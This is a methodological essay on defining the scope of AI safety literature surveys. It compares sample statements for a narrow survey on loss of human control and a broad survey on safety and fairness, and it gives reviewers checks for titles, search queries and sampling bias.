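Here is a statement for a narrow survey.

> *Keeping Advanced AI Under Human Control: A Survey of Technical Methods*
>
> This survey is for researchers choosing a project on loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It covers methods proposed or tested for preventing such situations. It leaves out fairness, privacy and misuse because these problems can occur while people remain in control. We include a method from those areas only if someone has applied it to loss of control. We did not search for fairness terms, so our counts do not show how much safety researchers study fairness. Appendix A lists surveys of the topics we left out, and Appendix B gives every search as we ran it.

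A broad survey needs a different title and different rulings.

> *Preventing Harm from AI Systems: A Survey of Safety and Fairness Research*
>
> This survey is for officials and funders who need an overview of research on harm from AI. It covers work that aims to measure, prevent or reduce physical injury, unfair treatment or loss of human control caused by what an AI system does. It includes critiques of the measures it describes, and arguments against using a system at all. It leaves out copyright, energy use and job losses because these result from how companies build and adopt AI, not from a system's particular decisions or actions. We searched for each of the three harms separately and report separate totals. The combined total does not measure research on catastrophic risk. Appendix A lists surveys of the topics we left out, and Appendix B gives the exact searches.

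A good way to test a statement is to try it on particular papers.

| Paper | Narrow survey | Broad survey |
|---|---|---|
| The study of salary estimates by Keita and colleagues | Out | In |
| The 2025 study that used interpretability to reduce hiring bias | Out | In |
| A method for supervising systems more capable than their overseers | In | In |
| An argument that courts should not use risk scores | Out | In |
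| A general method for training classifiers on wrongly labelled data | Out | Out, unless it addresses one of the three harms |
| A study of copyright in training data | Out | Out |

Both statements are defensible. Each title matches the survey's contents, and each reason for leaving out a topic also applies to other topics. For example, the narrow survey leaves out misuse for the same reason it leaves out fairness. The broad survey is only relatively broad, as the classifier example shows. It would still leave out many papers on noisy data, which were the largest group in the review of 383 safety papers.

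If space is short, the full list of rulings can go in an appendix. The definition and main exclusions should still appear in the abstract because, as Page and colleagues point out, some readers can access only the abstract.

### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer can test a survey's title by reading only the chapter headings and guessing the title from them. If the guess is much narrower than the real title, the real title is too broad. *Safety at Scale*, by Ma and colleagues, would probably fail this test because the threats it covers are mostly attacks. This is the easiest fault to fix, because the author only has to change the title.

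A mismatch between the definition and the search takes more work to fix. A reviewer can suspect one when the definition includes a kind of harm that has no term in the query. To confirm it, the reviewer can take two or three well-known papers that the definition covers and check their titles and abstracts against the printed search. The paper on equality of opportunity by Hardt and colleagues is a good one to try, because the query for the 383 safety papers would have missed it. If the search misses such papers, the author has to run a new search or narrow the definition.

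Some authors mention fairness in the introduction as a reason AI safety matters, but leave it out of their taxonomy. Searching the file for "fair" and "bias" is usually enough to detect this. If every match is in the introduction or the reference list, readers will expect a discussion that the survey doesn't contain. Amodei and colleagues avoid this problem because they say in their introduction that they will discuss something else.

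The hardest fault to spot is a claim about what a field studies that rests on a sample excluding papers that would contradict it. To check for this, the reviewer should imagine such a paper and ask whether the search, the inclusion criteria and the labels would allow it to count against the claim. For example, *Whose Safety?* assigns research on discrimination to ethics, so it can't support the claim that safety researchers rarely write about race. An author who makes such a claim can keep the number but should describe it as a result about papers that fit a particular definition of safety.

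A reviewer who thinks that fairness belongs in AI safety can reasonably ask that a narrow survey have an accurate title, give a reason for excluding fairness and include a few references, but shouldn't demand a different survey because they disagree with its scope.
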